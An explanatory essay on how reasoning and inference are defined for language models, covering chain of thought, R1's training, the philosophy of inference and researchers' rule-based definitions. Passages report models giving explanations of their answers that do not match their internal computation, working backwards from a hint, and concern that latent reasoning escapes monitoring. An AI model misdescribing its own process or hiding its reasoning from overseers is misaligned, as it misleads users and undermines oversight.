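# Defining reasoning and reasoning behaviour in language models

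## What do premises, conclusions and written reasoning mean for a language model?

Reasoning is the process of drawing conclusions from premises. Mondorf and Plank (2024) define it in nearly these words in *Beyond Accuracy*, a survey of research on how language models handle reasoning tasks, and they stress the process rather than the endpoint. A premise is information from which someone draws a conclusion. A conclusion is the claim or decision that reasoning ends in, and an inference is a step from premises to a conclusion. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now answer many questions that people answer by reasoning, and their output often includes what look like reasoning steps. Whether the models reason depends on how they get from the question to the answer.

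The example throughout is a small puzzle: "Ann is older than Ben. Ben is older than Cara. Who is oldest?" The two statements are premises, and "Ann is oldest" is the conclusion. Strictly, the conclusion also needs two unstated premises. One is that age order carries over, so anyone older than Ben is also older than everyone younger than Ben. The other is that the question concerns only these three people. If all four premises are true, the conclusion must be true.

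The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abduction* (2011, last revised 2025) distinguishes deduction from induction and abduction by this guarantee, which the other two lack. Induction relies on observed frequencies. For example, if 96 per cent of Flemish college students speak both Dutch and French, and Louise is a Flemish college student, we might infer that she speaks both, though she could belong to the other 4 per cent. Abduction infers what would best explain some facts. If Tim and Harry ended their friendship after a terrible row, but a witness has just seen them jogging together, they have presumably made up.

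New information can undermine the conclusion about Tim and Harry. If they are former business partners who still have money matters to settle, the jog has another explanation. By contrast, "Ann is older than Cara" follows from its premises no matter what information is added, but it is guaranteed to be true only if those premises are true. If Ann is really the youngest, the conclusion is false because a premise is false, even though the inference is still valid.

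### From the question to the next token

A language model is a system that assigns probabilities to the next token, which is a word or part of a word, given the text so far. In an example from *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), an illustrative model given the phrase "So long and thanks for" assigns "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" a probability of 0.33. To generate text, a program picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again on the longer text. In the example, once "all" has been added, the probability that "the" comes next is 0.77. The process repeats until the model produces a special token that marks the end of the response.

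For the puzzle, the program first splits the sentences into tokens. It replaces each token with an index number and each index number with an embedding, a list of perhaps 768 or 1,024 numbers. These lists pass through the layers of a neural network, and the last layer outputs a probability for every token in the vocabulary. One run through the network is called a forward pass. A well-trained model gives "Ann" a high probability. According to Jurafsky and Martin, prediction produces answers because the training text contains many questions followed by answers, so an answer is a likely continuation of a question. This explains why a name comes next, but not how the network arrives at "Ann" rather than "Cara".

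Most large language models are transformers, a type of network that Jurafsky and Martin (2025) describe in an earlier draft of *Speech and Language Processing*. A transformer has a stack of layers, from 12 to 96 or more, and each layer updates the list of numbers that belongs to each token. Part of the update is attention, which mixes in information from earlier tokens. In simplified form, the result for token *i* is

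$$a_i = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij}\, x_j$$

Here $x_j$ is the current list for token *j*, and the weights $\alpha_{ij}$ add up to 1. Token *j* gets more weight the more similar its list is to token *i*'s. In the full version, the network compares learned transformations of the lists. Jurafsky and Martin illustrate this with the words "The chicken didn't cross the road because it". At "it", attention gives high weight to both "chicken" and "road", since "it" could still refer to either. In the puzzle, attention could bring information from the first sentence to the second "Ben", which links the two premises, but experiments are needed to check whether a particular model does this.

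A token's hidden state is its list of numbers at any given layer. *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026), a thesis that uses these states as data, describes them as a representation that changes from layer to layer until the model converts the last one into next-token probabilities. They are "hidden" only because they don't appear in the text output. Anyone with access to the network can read the numbers, though interpreting them is much harder.

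Because the number of layers is fixed, one forward pass can perform only a limited number of consecutive steps. A later token can draw on the hidden states of earlier tokens, but each layer draws only on the layer beneath it. In a standard transformer, a result from the top layer can therefore reach the bottom layer only through the token that the program picks. If a problem needs more consecutive steps than the layers allow, the model has to write intermediate results into the text.

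In machine learning, "inference" also means running a trained model to generate text. A model that completes "So long and thanks for" is performing inference in this sense, which does not imply that it has drawn a conclusion from anything.

### Written reasoning

The text that a model produces before its final answer is its written reasoning, or chain of thought. The term "chain of thought" comes from *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022). At the time, people usually showed a model a few questions with bare answers, followed by a new question. Wei and colleagues added worked steps to the example answers. In one example, Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3 balls each. The worked answer stated that the 2 cans hold 6 balls and that 5 + 6 = 11, where a bare answer would give only 11. The model then produced its own steps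 for the new question. With eight such examples, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, more than doubled for the largest GPT and PaLM models (the PaLM model had 540 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network). Models with far fewer than 100 billion parameters produced fluent but illogical chains, and their accuracy did not improve.

Wei and colleagues also tested simpler explanations for the gain. They had the model produce a row of dots in place of the steps, to see whether the extra tokens helped merely by giving it more computation. They also moved the steps to after the answer, to see whether the worked examples only helped the model draw on relevant knowledge. Both variants did about as well as no steps at all, so the content of the steps and their position before the answer both mattered, at least for these models and word problems. The researchers still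 left open whether the network was "actually 'reasoning'". Their own data gave them reason for caution, since 2 of the 50 correct answers they checked by hand followed faulty chains that happened to reach the right number.

Chain-of-thought prompting is now mostly obsolete, because developers train models to produce the steps without examples in the prompt. A reasoning model is a language model trained, usually by reinforcement learning, to produce long written reasoning before it answers. Reinforcement learning adjusts a model so that outputs with high rewards become more likely. For reasoning models, the reward typically comes from an automatic check, such as comparing a mathematical answer with the known solution or running a program against tests. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) singles out R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, as an influential example of this approach.

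DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the recipe most plainly for a preliminary model, R1-Zero. The prompt template asked for a reasoning process between one pair of tags and an answer between another. The reward had two parts with equal weight: one for a correct answer and one for using the tags properly. No part of it depended on whether the steps were any good. For each question the system sampled 16 responses and scored response *i* against the rest of its group:

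$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_{16})}$$

Suppose all 16 responses use the tags properly and 4 have the right answer. Each right response scores about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58, and training makes the right ones more likely. The score applies to the whole response, so a bad step in a response with the right answer gets the same credit as a good one.

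R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 problems of the AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Its responses grew much longer, with more checking and more changes of approach, although DeepSeek had supplied no examples of either. They also mixed English and Chinese. For R1, DeepSeek added a reward for keeping to one language, which made the text easier to read but performance slightly worse. So the written reasoning of a model like R1 depends partly on what helps it reach right answers and partly on what its developers want to read.

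Intermediate work doesn't all have to pass through text. *Predictive Latents for Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) contrasts chain of thought with Coconut, a 2024 method that feeds the model's hidden state back in as the next input, with no token in between. The issue drew wide attention in September 2026, when The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that a technique behind Astra, a new OpenAI model, improved its performance but left less of its "thinking" visible. Hashim (2026), in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, explains that people are worried because they can monitor written intermediate results, and a change of architecture could make that harder.

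### Answer, text, procedure, mechanism

Suppose a model receives the puzzle about Ann, Ben and Cara and writes, "Ann is older than Ben, and Ben is older than Cara, so Ann is also older than Cara. The answer is Ann." The first sentence is the written reasoning, and "Ann" is the final answer. Anyone who reads the output can check that the answer is right and that the first sentence is a sound argument for it.

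The procedure is the sequence of steps the model took to get from the puzzle to the answer, and several procedures give "Ann" on the puzzle's original wording. A model might combine the two premises, obtain "Ann is older than Cara", and pick the person who is older than both others. It might strike out everyone who is younger than somebody (Ben, then Cara) and return whoever is left, which is also good reasoning but never compares Ann with Cara. It might return the first name in the text. Or it might have been trained on so many puzzles of this form that the sentence pattern alone is enough to produce the answer. Changing the wording of the puzzle can distinguish some of these procedures.

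The mechanism is the set of internal parts, and the causal interactions among them, that carry out the procedure. Different mechanisms can carry out the same procedure. A child can do column addition with a pencil and a machine can do it with gears, and two networks could both return the first name using quite different layers and attention weights. Knowing the procedure lets someone predict what the model will do with a new puzzle, while knowing the mechanism means being able to identify the parts responsible and, ideally, to change the answer by changing them.

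In a reasoning model, the procedure may run partly through the text, since each token becomes input for the next forward pass. The model may write "Ann is also older than Cara" and then use that result to reach its answer. It could also write the same words without using them, having settled on the answer before it wrote anything, so the text alone isn't enough to tell which happened.

A language model's explanation of how it reached an answer can differ from the computation that produced it. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes an example found by tracing computations inside Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model added 36 and 59, one internal path estimated the sum while another worked out its last digit, and together they produced 95. When the researchers asked how it got the answer, the model described the school method of carrying the 1. Anthropic suggests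 that a model learns to explain arithmetic from explanations people have written, but has to develop its own way of doing it. If so, there is no particular reason to expect the explanation to match the computation.

The same researchers compared cases of written reasoning. On a problem that required the square root of 0.64, they found internal features (patterns of activity that stand for a concept) for the intermediate step that appeared in the text. On a problem that required the cosine of a large number, the text described a calculation, but they found no sign of one inside the model. This is limited evidence that no calculation took place, because Anthropic says the method captures only a fraction of the computation, even on short prompts. The results with hints are more informative. When the researchers supplied a hint about the answer, the model sometimes worked backwards from it, finding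 intermediate steps that would lead there. So if a user adds "I think it's Ann" to the puzzle, the model might write exactly the argument above either because it combined the premises or because the answer was already fixed and this argument usually goes with it.

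## What makes a step from premises to a conclusion an inference?

People can also give a sound argument for an answer they reached another way. For example, a child who always picks the first name may still be able to explain, when prompted, why Ann is oldest. Philosophers have tried to say what is missing in such cases. They write mainly about humans, with small children and animals as the hard cases, and they disagree most about how much a reasoner must understand about the step from premises to conclusion.

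### Arguments and reasoning

An argument is a set of propositions, some of them premises and one the conclusion. "Ann is older than Ben, Ben is older than Cara, so Ann is older than Cara" is a valid argument even if nobody ever thinks of it. Reasoning is a process in which someone's beliefs change. In *Logic and Reasoning*, Harman (1984) warns against confusing the two, because rules of logic concern arguments and aren't rules about what to believe.

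Modus ponens, the rule that *p* and "if *p* then *q*" together imply *q*, has no exceptions. The matching advice about belief would be to believe *q* whenever you believe *p* and "if *p* then *q*". Harman gives two reasons why this is bad advice. First, *q* may be absurd. If you believe both premises about Ann, Ben and Cara, and then see birth certificates that list Cara as older than Ann, you should give up a premise rather than accept the conclusion. Second, anyone's beliefs imply endless trivialities, such as that 10,001 + 1 = 10,002, and storing them would clutter a finite mind.

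A conclusion can also be less likely than any of its premises. Someone who is 90 per cent sure of each of ten independent claims should be only about 35 per cent sure that all ten are true, even though the ten claims together imply exactly that. Harman therefore claims only, in *Change in View* (1986), that if your beliefs immediately imply something, that *can* be a reason to believe it.

This definition of reasoning needs adjusting to fit the puzzle, because people who solve it don't believe that Ann, Ben and Cara exist. They only suppose that the premises are true. Wright (2013), in *Comment on Paul Boghossian, "What is inference"*, handles such cases by replacing belief with acceptance, which includes supposing something for the sake of argument.

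### Causing a belief and inferring it

In *What is inference?*, Boghossian (2012) gives an example in which he wakes up and recalls that it rained last night. He knows that if it rained last night, the streets are wet, so he concludes that the streets are wet. The first two beliefs cause the third.

Causation isn't enough to make a step an inference, because one belief can cause another without any reasoning. In an example from Broome's *Responses*, a reply to critics of his book on reasoning, you notice the sun setting behind a tree on a hilltop, and this makes you remember that a building stood there long ago. The belief about the sun causes the belief about the building, but you don't infer the second from the first.

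A thought can also depend on the content of an earlier thought without being inferred from it. Boghossian (2018), in *Delimiting the Boundaries of Inference*, describes a depressive who, whenever he thinks "I am having so much fun", then thinks "But there is so much suffering in the world". The content of the first thought causes the second, but the man isn't treating his fun as evidence of suffering. Boghossian uses this example against Hilary Kornblith, who counts any interaction among representations as reasoning if it happens because of their content. Kornblith's example is the piping plover, which feigns a broken wing to draw predators away from its nest but stops doing so for a particular animal once it learns from experience that the animal is harmless.

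Boghossian's proposal for what the depressive lacks is known as the Taking Condition. It requires that anyone who infers be "taking his premises to support his conclusion" and draw the conclusion for that reason (quoted in McHugh and Way, 2016, *Against the Taking Condition*). On this view, Boghossian makes an inference when he concludes from last night's rain that the streets are wet, because he takes the rain to support that conclusion. The depressive does not take his fun to support any conclusion, so he makes no inference.

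The dispute depends on what it means to "take" the premises to support the conclusion. McHugh and Way read this as *representing* the premises as supporting the conclusion, for example by believing that they do. They distinguish this from merely *treating* the premises as support, which means handling them in a way that would be appropriate only if they supported the conclusion. They accept that everyone who infers treats the premises as support, but deny that everyone who infers also represents them as support.

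One of Boghossian's arguments for the stronger requirement is that it explains the difference between deduction and induction, because in deduction people take their premises to guarantee the conclusion, and in induction they take them to make it likely. McHugh and Way answer that people often reason with no opinion about which of the two they are doing. Another argument concerns Fermat's Last Theorem, which follows from the basic axioms of arithmetic. Nobody can infer the theorem from the axioms in one step, which Boghossian explains by saying that nobody can see in one step that the axioms support it. But whatever prevents people from seeing the support in one step might itself prevent them from making the inference, whether or not inference requires seeing the support.

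### Carroll's regress

The simplest way to understand taking is as a further belief, namely that the premises support the conclusion. Lewis Carroll's dialogue *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, published in the journal *Mind* in 1895, shows why this leads to trouble. According to Abeles and Moktefi's (2017) introduction to the dialogue, it drew no response in Carroll's lifetime, though philosophers of logic now regard it as a classic.

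The Tortoise asks Achilles to consider an argument from Euclid:

- (A) Things that are equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
- (B) Two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing.
- (Z) So those two sides are equal to each other.

The Tortoise accepts A and B but not Z, and challenges Achilles to force him to accept Z by logic. Achilles asks him to accept a further claim, C: if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise accepts C and has Achilles write it down, but still does not accept Z. Achilles objects that anyone who accepts A, B and C must accept Z. The Tortoise replies that this is another conditional, which Achilles should write down as D: if A, B and C are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise accepts D too, then asks for E. When the narrator returns some months later, the Tortoise has counted a thousand and one steps and expects several million more.

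If $H_1$ is the claim C, $H_2$ is D, and so on, the notebook fills up by the rule

$$H_{n+1} = \text{if } A, B, H_1, \ldots, H_n \text{ are true, then } Z \text{ is true.}$$

Every line is true, because A and B by themselves imply Z, so the Tortoise makes no mistake in accepting any of them. But however many he accepts, he has only added premises and has not yet drawn the conclusion.

Suppose that someone solving the age puzzle accepts both premises and, as the Taking Condition requires, also believes that they support "Ann is older than Cara". If this belief works as a third premise, the condition applies again, and the solver must also believe that all three premises support the conclusion. That belief becomes a fourth premise, and so on without end. Since people do solve such puzzles, something other than another accepted premise must take them from the premises to the conclusion.

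Harman points out that giving the Tortoise a rule of inference instead of another premise isn't enough if accepting the rule just means agreeing to it. A Tortoise who agrees to "From A and B, infer Z" can still refuse to infer Z. He also needs to be ready to draw the conclusion. Harman adds that this readiness isn't specially logical, since getting from any beliefs to any conclusion requires something like it.

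Wright argues that even if taking is not a premise, the regress comes back whatever the content of the taking state, as long as that state controls the inference. If the content is general, for example that whenever *x* is older than *y* and *y* is older than *z*, one may conclude that *x* is older than *z*, then the solver has to recognise that Ann, Ben and Cara are an instance, which looks like another inference. If the content is specific to Ann, Ben and Cara, the solver presumably has to work it out from something more general, because people can solve endlessly many such puzzles, and that looks like an inference too. The regress remains a problem even if all this happens unconsciously, because no finite system can complete an infinite series of steps.

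Boghossian once thought these problems could not be solved but now believes they can. He suggests that people get into the taking state through an intuition that the conclusion must be true if the premises are, and that intuitions don't need further support in the way that beliefs do. He compares the state's role in leading to the conclusion to that of a tennis player's general intention to hit a backhand if the ball comes to the left and a forehand if it comes to the right. This intention guides the player's strokes without any inference in between.

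Smithies, in *Inference Without the Taking Condition*, argues that the tennis player does make an inference. The player hits a backhand only because he believes that the ball is coming to his left, and combining that belief with his intention has the form of an inference, even if it happens too fast for conscious thought. Smithies does not claim to show that Boghossian's kind of guidance is impossible. But the tennis example can't settle the matter, because it stops the regress only for someone who already agrees that the player isn't inferring.

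### Reasoning as following a rule

Broome's account avoids the regress by describing reasoning as an operation that a person carries out. In his book *Rationality Through Reasoning* (2013), as McHugh and Way quote it in *Broome on Reasoning*, reasoning is "a rule-governed operation on the contents of your conscious attitudes". Attitudes include beliefs and intentions. A person who believes that it is raining, and that the snow will melt if it is raining, might follow the rule

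$$\langle p;\ \text{belief}\rangle,\ \ \langle \text{if } p \text{ then } q;\ \text{belief}\rangle \ \longrightarrow\ \langle q;\ \text{belief}\rangle$$

and come to believe that the snow will melt. The rule has to mention the attitude as well as its content, for a reason that Broome illustrates with a sponsored marathon. If you intend to raise money for famine relief, and believe that running the marathon is the best way to do it, you may reason your way to an intention to run. If you merely believe that you *will* raise the money, you normally won't.

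*Comments on Boghossian* (Broome, 2012) argues that following a rule is acting on a disposition with two parts, and doesn't require believing that the rule tells you to do something. You are disposed to take the step, and the step is disposed to seem right to you relative to the rule. Seeming right means that you recognise you might be wrong and that checking would make sense; it doesn't have to involve any feeling. Someone who answers "54" when asked for nine sixes can check by subtracting 6 from 60, whereas someone who picks the number 125 at random has nothing to check. Similarly, in the sunset case, you can check whether there was once a building on the hill, but not whether the sunset was the *right* thing to remind you of it.

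On this account the rule isn't a premise, so it doesn't go into the Tortoise's notebook. But the account raises another worry, which Broome takes from Wittgenstein. If the rule you follow is just whatever seems right to you, it seems that you can never break it, so it's hardly a rule. Broome replies with the case of a student adding up a long column of numbers. An answer may seem right on one attempt even though the student would usually get a different one. The right answer by the student's own rule is the one they would get most often over repeated attempts, so the student can break that rule. The rule may itself be wrong, as with a student who consistently takes 1000 + 2 to be 1004. In both cases the student is still reasoning, though incorrectly.

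Broome thinks that someone with this disposition implicitly takes the premises to support the conclusion, so the Taking Condition holds for reasoning about what to believe. But he denies that taking is what makes the process reasoning. In *Responses*, he compares taking to having two legs. Human beings have two legs, and being human is essential to having the right to vote, but having two legs is not essential to having that right. He also denies that a reasoner has to think in terms of reasons. A person can follow the childish rule of not stepping on the lines in the pavement while thinking that there is no reason to follow it.

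Hlobil, in *Against Boghossian, Wright, and Broome on Inference*, proposes a different test for such accounts. Someone might say, "Ann is older than Ben and Ben is older than Cara, therefore Ann is older than Cara, but that's a bad inference." Hlobil holds that making an inference while judging it to be bad is either impossible or seriously irrational, and that any account of inference should explain why.

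Hlobil argues that Broome's account does not explain why it is irrational to make an inference while judging it to be bad. Things can seem right to people who know that they aren't. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines look unequal, and it is rational to believe that they are equal while they still look unequal. If inferring were only a matter of acting on a disposition and having the result seem right, it should be just as rational to keep inferring while judging the inference bad. Hlobil also objects that Boghossian, because he treats rule-following as unanalysable, cannot explain why it is irrational to follow a rule in a way you believe to be incorrect.

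The Taking Condition seems to explain why Hlobil's speaker is irrational, since a speaker who takes the premises to support the conclusion, and also judges that they don't, has contradictory beliefs. McHugh and Way object that it is also irrational to believe something while believing that there is no reason to believe it. This can't be because every belief comes with a second belief that there is a reason for it, or nobody could believe anything without believing infinitely many things. If that irrationality doesn't require an extra belief, the irrationality in Hlobil's case may not either. The objection removes one of the better arguments for the Taking Condition, but it doesn't provide the explanation that Hlobil asks for.

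### Inference without taking

Wright concludes that philosophers should drop the Taking Condition. On his "Simple Proposal", people infer a conclusion from premises when they accept the premises and, for that reason, move to accept the conclusion. He compares this with ordinary action. A woman wants a beer, believes there is beer in the fridge, and walks to the kitchen. Her desire and belief fully explain the walk. She doesn't also need to think that they give her good reason to go.

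This account keeps inference as something people do, but it relies on the idea of doing something for a reason, which Wright admits he has no analysis of. He also admits that bad patterns of reasoning pose a difficulty. Some people regularly argue that if it rained, the streets are wet, and it did not rain, so the streets are not wet. Wright compares the rules of basic inference to standards that people must largely meet to have beliefs at all. An invalid pattern can't be such a standard, so something else would have to make these people's mistake an inference.

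Smithies argues that the Taking Condition excludes too many inferences. A toddler who hears the front door open and says "Dada!" seems to have inferred who is there, and so does a dog that fetches its ball. Neither is likely to have the concept of one thing supporting another. Adults also make inferences without being aware of them. You might go to bed wondering whether a friend will cancel tomorrow's bike ride because of the forecast, and wake up knowing that he will.

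Boghossian replies to some of these cases. He argues that taking can be tacit, just as practised phone users no longer think about the steps for unlocking the phone but can recover them when something goes wrong. He conjectures that children acquire a general idea of what follows from what at about three or four, when they learn to tell appearance from reality. He is willing to exclude animals, because he is interested in inference for which people can hold the reasoner responsible, and he doubts that animals have enough control over their thoughts for that.

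This last step is hard to accept. As Smithies observes, nobody holds toddlers responsible for their actions either, yet toddlers act for reasons. They may lack the ability to reflect on their reasons, and responsibility may well require that ability, but it doesn't follow that acting for reasons or inferring requires it.

The most damaging objection is that the Taking Condition fails to separate inference from association, which it was meant to do in the depressive example. Smithies imagines that the depressive does take his own fun to support the conclusion that the world is full of suffering, and that this causes him, by association, to believe that he is the King of Spain. He clearly hasn't inferred this. But if taking can set off that belief by association, it could set off the belief about suffering in the same way, and then the depressive would meet the condition without inferring anything.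 So taking has to cause the conclusion in the right way. According to McHugh and Way, Boghossian acknowledges this, and they expect the taking requirement to be superfluous once someone works out what the right way is.

### Bare inferential transitions

In *Inferential Transitions*, Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum ask what kind of psychological process inference is, leaving aside when an inference justifies its conclusion. They treat unconscious inferences as no less central than conscious ones. They mainly contrast inference with association, in the psychologist's sense of a link formed through conditioning.

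Inferences respond to evidence in a way that associations don't. If you learn that bananas are really red and that an elaborate prank made you think they were yellow, you will stop inferring that something is yellow from the fact that it is a banana. But if an experiment has taught you to think of the sun exploding whenever you think of the American president, learning that the two are unrelated won't break the association. It breaks when you repeatedly encounter one without the other.

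Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum cite an experiment in which Reverberi and colleagues (2012) showed people a statement of the form "if *p* then *q*" for 2.5 seconds, then flashed *p* for 50 milliseconds, too briefly for conscious awareness. This made *q* easier to process, but flashing *q* did not make *p* easier to process. An association should work in both directions, so the asymmetry suggests that people were unconsciously applying modus ponens. Another example is that people who endure harsh initiations like the group more afterwards. Association should make them like it less, since it links the group with pain. The change makes sense as an inference: I'm not stupid, I would be stupid to go through this for a mediocre group, so the group must be excellent. The effect disappears in people who think they are stupid, as expected if the inference depends on the first premise.

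To cover such cases, Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum define a *bare inferential transition*. A step from one mental state to another is of this kind if it meets three conditions:

1. Both states are representations with parts, as a sentence has words.
2. A rule built into the system leads from the first to the second because of how those parts are arranged.
3. No outside factor is responsible for the step.

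For example, a mind might have the rule that if X is an adjective-noun, X is a noun. It would then go from "Bertha is a brown cow" to "Bertha is a cow", and from "this is a green car" to "this is a car". The rule can refer only to this kind of form and to logical words such as "if" and "not". A system with a fixed routine that goes from "it is raining" to "the streets are wet" would not be inferring, because its rule is about rain and streets.

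In the age puzzle, "older than" is not a logical word, so the form of the two premises isn't enough to yield "Ann is older than Cara". On Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's account, a solver infers this only by also representing and using the unstated premise that "older than" is transitive. A solver who doesn't use that premise may still get the right answer through an association learned from earlier puzzles. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum discuss the step from "apples are red" to "apples are coloured" in the same way.

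On their account, a rule is built into a system if the system would always make the corresponding step in the absence of errors, such as those caused by limited memory or brain injury. The system doesn't have to represent the rule, which is how they avoid Carroll's regress. How often a system makes the right step doesn't settle whether the rule is built in, because a system could usually conform to modus ponens without having it built in, or have it built in and often fail to apply it. Telling these cases apart requires knowing what counts as an error for that system, which is harder to determine than how often it gets the answer right.

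Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum also describe *rich* inferential transitions, which are closer to Boghossian's notion because the person is disposed to endorse the step by thinking "this, therefore that". By contrast, they imagine a logician who rejects modus ponens in theory but whose mind applies it anyway, so her inferences are bare. Their whole account assumes the contested view that thoughts have a sentence-like structure, which they do not try to prove. If that view is false, people make no bare inferential transitions either.

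### What would a system need in order to infer?

Suppose a system, human or not, receives the premises about Ann and Ben and about Ben and Cara, and produces "Ann is older than Cara". For Harman, reasoning is a change of view, so the system must have beliefs to revise, and it should be able to give up a premise as well as add a conclusion. With Wright's amendment, the system would only need to accept the premises temporarily, as a human solver does.

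Boghossian's account is the strictest. It requires the system to be trying to find out what it has reason to believe, to take the premises to support the conclusion, at least tacitly, and to have enough control over the step for others to hold it responsible. He excludes machines because they fail the last condition, since people would at most blame their designers, builders or users. Wright and Smithies don't require the system to take the premises to support the conclusion, but they still require it to accept the conclusion *for the reason* that it accepts the premises. Neither explains what that amounts to, so their accounts are difficult to apply to an unfamiliar kind of system.

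On Broome's account, an inference requires conscious attitudes and a rule that the system actively follows. The system must treat its answer as something that could be wrong by its own standard and that it could check, so producing the same answer every time is not enough. It need not believe that the premises support the conclusion. The AI researchers Lawrence and Maasch draw on this account in their own definition of reasoning.

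To make a bare inferential transition, a system needs representations of the premises with the right internal structure, and a built-in rule that works on that structure. It doesn't need to be conscious, be an agent or endorse the step. An investigator could look for the representations and the rule without first deciding whether anyone should hold the system responsible for its conclusions. They would have to look inside the system, or at least test it on many variations of the puzzle, including some in which new evidence undercuts a premise.

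## How do AI researchers define reasoning?

AI researchers who define reasoning tend to describe it as a kind of computation, without asking whether the system is conscious or responsible for its conclusions. Many don't define reasoning at all, even in papers that report improvements in it. Lawrence and Maasch (2026) object to this in *Reasoning is a Learnable Rule-Based Process*, a position paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), because without a definition nobody can check how well a test measures reasoning (its construct validity).

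### Broad definitions

In *From Machine Learning to Machine Reasoning* (2011), Léon Bottou suggested that reasoning means manipulating existing knowledge to answer a new question. A program that has stored "Ann" as the answer to the age puzzle and returns it when given the same puzzle again isn't answering a new question. But questions can be new to different degrees, and it is unclear under Bottou's definition whether a puzzle with the same wording but with the names changed to Dan, Eve and Finn is new enough.

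Huang and Chang (2022), in *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models*, define reasoning as "thinking about something in a logical and systematic way", using evidence and past experience, to reach a conclusion or decision. They acknowledge that the term isn't clearly defined for language models. Researchers often mean informal reasoning, which relies on intuition, experience and common sense, but don't always say so. Huang and Chang's survey focuses on "informal deductive reasoning", such as concluding that all whales have kidneys because all whales are mammals and all mammals have kidneys. They caution in a footnote that their use of "reasoning" doesn't imply that models truly reason.

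Mondorf and Plank define reasoning as drawing conclusions from available information. This is broader than a definition limited to logical reasoning. It includes, for example, arguing that the streets aren't wet because it didn't rain, even though that conclusion doesn't follow logically. They compare their interest in the reasoning process with a method psychologists use, which is to ask people to think aloud while solving a problem because the conclusion alone reveals little about how they reached it.

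These definitions don't explain their most difficult term, an ordinary verb such as "thinking" or "drawing". A pupil who copies the answer "Ann" from the back of the book has used available information and ended up with a conclusion. Most people would deny that the pupil drew the conclusion, but the definition doesn't explain why. In *Beyond Reasoning Zombies*, an earlier version of their position paper, Lawrence and Maasch (2025) make a similar complaint about Huang and Chang's wording. They ask what qualifies as "logical" and "systematic", which system of logic applies, and how past experience differs from evidence. They want an operational definition, one that tells researchers what to observe or measure.

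### Reasoning as exact rule application

On Lawrence and Maasch's own definition, a reasoner selects rules and applies them, one after another, to its beliefs and evidence in order to update its beliefs. "Belief" is a technical term here and doesn't imply a mind. Beliefs are information that the system has produced in earlier steps or had at the start, while evidence comes from outside. Together with the current rules, they make up the system's state at step *t*:

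$$S_t = \langle B_t, E_t, R_t \rangle$$

The evidence $E_t$ includes everything received so far. The rule set $R_t$ contains local rules, which change beliefs, and meta rules, which change the rules themselves. Each step applies one of each:

$$B_{t+1} = r^L(B_t, E_{t+1}), \qquad R_{t+1} = r^M(R_t, B_{t+1}, E_{t+1})$$

Something has to choose which rules to apply. Lawrence and Maasch call this component a rule selector. It looks at the current rules, the current beliefs and any new evidence, and returns one rule. The full algorithm runs as follows:

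1. Start with some rules, beliefs and evidence.
2. If the stopping rule is satisfied, return the beliefs and a record of the steps.
3. Otherwise, take in any new evidence.
4. Select a local rule and apply it to get new beliefs.
5. Select a meta rule and apply it to get a new rule set.
6. Add the step to the record and go back to 2.

In the age puzzle, the two statements are the evidence, and the system starts with no beliefs. Suppose it has two local rules. The transitivity rule adds "X is older than Z" to the beliefs if the system already has "X is older than Y" and "Y is older than Z". The second rule adds "X is oldest" if X is older than everyone else in the puzzle. The selector first picks the transitivity rule, which adds "Ann is older than Cara", and then the second rule, which adds "Ann is oldest". The stopping rule ends the algorithm once the beliefs name an oldest person, which happens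 after two steps.

In this example, the meta rule is the identity, which returns the rules unchanged. It can do more in reinforcement learning. A program might estimate how much reward an action brings and, after each new reward, move the estimate part of the way towards that reward. The formula that moves the estimate is a local rule. If the program also learns to take smaller steps as its estimate improves, the formula for the step size is a meta rule.

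Lawrence and Maasch expect some readers to dismiss all this as a return to symbolic AI, the older tradition in which experts wrote rules by hand. They reply that a system can learn its rules from data. *Enhanced and Efficient Reasoning in Large Learning Models* (2026) illustrates why learned rules might matter with the question "Did Aristotle own a coffee making machine?" People and recent language models can answer it, though presumably neither were trained on that question. According to the paper, they chain rules they learned separately, perhaps one about when Aristotle lived and another about when such machines existed. The paper proposes a system, Robust Logic, that learns rules from examples and applies them one at a time to a representation of a scene. The chain is sound as long as the learned rules still hold for scenes that earlier steps have altered, but a rule that is reliable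 for ordinary scenes may fail for one the system has built up itself.

### Process validity and soundness

Lawrence and Maasch call a step valid if and only if it comes from applying a rule in the current rule set to the current state. The rule must be applied exactly, "not partially, not approximately, not sometimes". This requirement is process validity. A valid step is also sound if all its premises, which include the rules as well as the beliefs and evidence, are true by some external standard.

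Validity in this sense differs from validity in logic. The premises of a logically valid argument guarantee its conclusion, whereas a valid process can use any rule. A system whose only rule is "The first person named is the oldest" could apply it exactly to the puzzle and answer "Ann". The process would be valid and the answer right, but the process wouldn't be sound, because the rule is false. Broome's student who always takes 1000 + 2 to be 1004 would also meet the test of validity. A system that only roughly follows the transitivity rule would not, even if it happened to answer "Ann" this time.

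Validity doesn't depend on how the selector works either. Lawrence and Maasch accept that it could pick rules at random, or always pick the identity rule, so that the beliefs never change. In practice, this means a neural network can suggest the next step in a proof while an ordinary program carries it out exactly, and every step is valid even if the suggestions are poor. Lawrence and Maasch assign the selector, the stopping rule and the record to what they call the reasoner, and treat all three as external to the reasoning itself.

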